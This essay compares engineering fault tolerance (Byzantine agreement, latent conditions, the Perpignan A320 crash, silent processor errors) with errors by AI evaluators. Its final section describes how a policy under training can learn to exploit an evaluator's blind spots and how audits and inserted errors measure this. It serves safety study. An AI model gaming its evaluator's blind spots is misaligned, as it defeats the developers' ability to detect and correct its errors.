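The simplest code sends each symbol three times. The receiver can recover the symbol from one copy if the other two are missing, but if two copies are wrong in the same way, a majority vote picks the wrong symbol. If all three are missing, the receiver at least knows that the symbol is lost, whereas three identical wrong copies look like a perfect transmission. The code therefore guarantees correction of wrong symbols only up to a limited number of them. Within that limit, correcting an unknown error takes exactly as much redundancy as filling two known gaps, and this factor of two is far smaller than the factor of 550 for the valve.

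### Computers that stop and computers that send false messages

Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that if up to f computers in a group may send arbitrary false messages, the group needs at least 3f + 1 computers to agree on a decision.

An example with three computers shows why. Computer A tells B to "attack", but C tells B that A's message was "retreat". B can't tell whether A sent conflicting messages or C misreported what A said. With a fourth computer, B gets another report and can follow the majority.

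The proof assumes that messages arrive unaltered within a known time, that the recipient knows who sent each one, and that nobody knows in advance which computers are faulty. If faulty computers can fail only by stopping, f + 1 computers are enough under the same assumptions, because silence after the deadline reveals the fault. If messages can be delayed for an unknown but limited time, silence no longer proves a fault, and tolerating f stopped computers takes 2f + 1. If computers can sign their messages with signatures that prevent any other computer from forging or altering them, the 3f + 1 limit no longer applies.

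Evaluator errors are usually easier to tolerate, because each evaluator reports one verdict to the developer and can't tell different people different things. If at most f evaluators are wrong about an item and all the others are right, a majority vote among 2f + 1 evaluators gives the correct verdict.

| Number at fault | Total needed if the faults are known | Total needed if they are unknown and everyone sees the same reports | Total needed if faulty computers can send conflicting messages |
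|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

So the 3f + 1 rule overstates the problem for an ordinary panel of evaluators, where tolerating unrecognized faults again takes about twice as many evaluators as tolerating the same number of recognized ones. Everitt and colleagues likewise require more than twice as many sources as could be corrupt. All these guarantees fail if more evaluators are wrong than the developer allowed for, which a shared blind spot can easily cause.

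### Active failures and latent conditions

The British psychologist James Reason studied accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. In *Human error: models and management* (2000), he distinguished active failures from latent conditions, which are hidden weaknesses that build up in an organization. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot misreading an instrument or a nurse giving the wrong drug. Its effect is usually immediate.

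Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers. They can lead to mistakes, as understaffing does, or weaken a defense, as an unreliable alarm does. They may do no harm for years, until they combine with an active failure. Reason argued that safety work should concentrate on latent conditions because people can find and correct them before an accident, while the exact form of the next slip is hard to predict.

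In these terms, a wrong verdict is an active failure, and a form without a "can't tell" option is a latent condition. Reason's account describes how accidents develop but doesn't measure how much more harm hidden weaknesses do than visible ones. A decision is also easier to recognize as a latent condition after an accident than before.

### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

On November 27, 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and its pilots were checking the aircraft's systems. The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, published its final report in September 2010. Albright (2016) reproduces the report's history of the flight and its findings.

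An A320 has three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Normally, the flight computers prevent this by limiting the angle, whatever the pilot does with the controls.

Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the newly painted aircraft without covering the sensors, and water got into two of them. The water froze at about 32,000 feet. Sensors 1 and 2 stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both normal values for level flight. Because the readings were plausible and almost identical, the monitoring system gave no warning that the sensors were blocked.

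There was one indirect sign that the sensors had frozen. The aircraft's computers estimated its weight both from the angle of attack and from its takeoff weight minus the fuel used. The frozen sensors made the two estimates disagree, and a message to check the weight appeared, but nobody noticed it.

About 40 minutes after the sensors froze, the crew set out to test the aircraft's stall protection. Airbus's manual for such flights specified an altitude of 14,000 feet, but air traffic control had refused some of the crew's earlier requests, and they were improvising. They began at about 4,000 feet and leveled off at 3,000. They also skipped the step of reading out the minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight. The display showed minimum speeds too, but the computers derived these from the frozen sensors, so the displayed minimums fell as the aircraft slowed down.

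The captain let the speed drop and waited for the computers to intervene. The aircraft slowed past 107 knots, the minimum the protection should have maintained, and seven seconds later, at 99 knots, the stall warning sounded. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down. But as the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to its full nose-up position. Then the flight controls switched to a simpler mode without automatic trim. A message to adjust the trim by hand appeared, but nobody did so. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning.

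Sensor 3 was working and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, triggered the stall warning, but its correct readings did not activate the protection. The BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German accident investigators, explains how the flight computers on the closely related A321 used the sensors. They compared all three readings with their average and rejected any that differed too much. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed this check, the protection used only those two. If the computers on flight 888T followed the same rule, sensor 3 could not have activated the protection, whether or not they rejected it. Later in the upset, the system treated all three air data computers, which process the sensors' readings, as failed, but the Flight Safety Foundation attributes this to disagreements in the speed readings.

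The BFU investigated a 2014 incident near Pamplona, Spain, in which the flight computers of an A321 with 109 people on board rejected a correct sensor. Sensors 1 and 2 had frozen at nearly the same angle. As the aircraft sped up, the computers wrongly detected an approaching stall and pushed the nose down, until the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. During the descent, they rejected sensor 3 because its reading differed from the other two.

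Under this check, two sensors that fail together outweigh a third that works. If two are stuck at 4 degrees and the third correctly reads 10, the average is 6, which is 2 degrees from the wrong readings and 4 from the right one.

The crew stopped the descent by pulling back on the stick and had to keep pulling. They got a fault message for sensor 3, and technicians on the ground first suggested switching off its air data unit if necessary, which didn't help. After looking at the readings, the technicians suspected that the two sensors that agreed were frozen. The crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, which disabled the faulty protection, and landed safely. A later US rule required airlines to upgrade the software in these flight computers or replace them.

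In the Perpignan accident, a recognized failure would probably have been far less dangerous. When two air data computers fail visibly, the aircraft switches to a mode with fewer protections, so the crew would have had no reason to test an unavailable protection. They were testing for hidden failures, but they flew as if the protection were certain to work. The Airbus manual instructed crews to expect that it might fail and to decide beforehand when to stop. At 14,000 feet, they would have had far more room to recover.

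*Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), by two BEA investigators, describes the rinsing as an active failure. It also lists latent failures, including the lack of special training and of rules for such flights, and the decision to base the checks on a manual that Airbus used for its own acceptance flights. The crew also overlooked two messages that did appear. The accident therefore illustrates how an unrecognized failure can do harm, but it can't show how much of the harm occurred because the failure was unrecognized.

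### Processors that miscalculate without warning

Large data centers have a problem that more closely resembles an evaluator's blind spot. Some processor cores, the independent computing units in a chip, give wrong results for particular calculations without crashing or reporting an error. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines (*Cores that don't count*, 2021).

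Hochschild and colleagues rank the possible outcomes by risk. The least risky is a wrong answer that software detects almost immediately, while it can still repeat the calculation. An error detected too late for that is worse, and one that nobody ever detects is the worst. In one case, a core encrypted data incorrectly but reversed the error when it decrypted them. A test that encrypted and decrypted a file on that core would have passed, but decrypting the file on any other core produced gibberish. Similarly, a judge that has the same misconception as the policy won't detect the errors that result from it.

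*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), by Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, describes how engineers at Meta, then called Facebook, traced a similar fault through several layers of software. A system was losing files as it decompressed them. It calculated each file's size before writing it, but one core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, the correct result rounded down. Because the calculated size was 0, the system skipped the file. The same core gave the correct result for 1.1 to the power of 52.

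Nothing in the system's logs pointed to the processor, and Dixit and colleagues report that such errors can take months to trace. But once they had found the faulty calculation, they could test other processors for it, because they knew the right answer. A later paper from Meta, *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), describes two ways of testing, one on machines taken out of service and one alongside normal work. The tests have to continue because faults can depend on temperature and appear as a chip ages.

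### How far the comparison holds

Hardware faults do not change in response to a test. If engineers add a test that finds 90% of a valve's hidden faults, the valve does not start to fail more often in the ways the test misses. Training can make a policy fail more often in the ways its evaluator misses, because it reinforces those failures.

A common way to detect damage to a computer file is to store a 32-bit checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents. Random damage has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of leaving this number unchanged. That low error rate offers no protection against someone who knows the formula, because they can easily alter a file so that an ordinary checksum still matches. A policy can learn to exploit an evaluator's errors in a similar way without knowing the evaluator's formula, because training rewards any change that happens to pass.

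Delayed detection can also do more harm in training than in the valve example. In the valve formula, testing twice as often halves the time without protection. But suppose outputs in a blind spot start at 0.1% of a policy's output and double every 25 training steps, and each audit detects them and brings them back to 0.1%. If audits happen every 200 steps, these outputs reach about 26% before each one. Auditing every 100 steps reduces their total number by 88%. In cases like this, the engineering ratios understate the value of early detection.

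In other cases, they may overstate it. Many evaluator errors never spread. The missing tests in Zhang's programming problems, for example, were mostly specific to one problem. A judge with a small blind spot also still judges most outputs correctly, whereas a failed emergency valve offers no protection. The factor of 550 compares periods without protection, so it doesn't estimate how much worse a policy becomes.

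Engineers can also check a system against something they already know. They can see whether a valve closes, and they know what 1.1 to the power of 53 is. Even the technicians who diagnosed the frozen sensors near Pamplona knew that readings in flight normally change. Evaluators of hard tasks may have no equivalent test for their verdicts when nobody knows the right answer.

Engineers sometimes check a test by introducing a fault to see whether the test finds it. Developers can similarly insert wrong outputs among those an evaluator judges and count how many it rejects. If it rejects 95 of 100, they can estimate that it catches about 95% of errors of that kind. But they can insert only errors they know how to make, and a policy may produce others.
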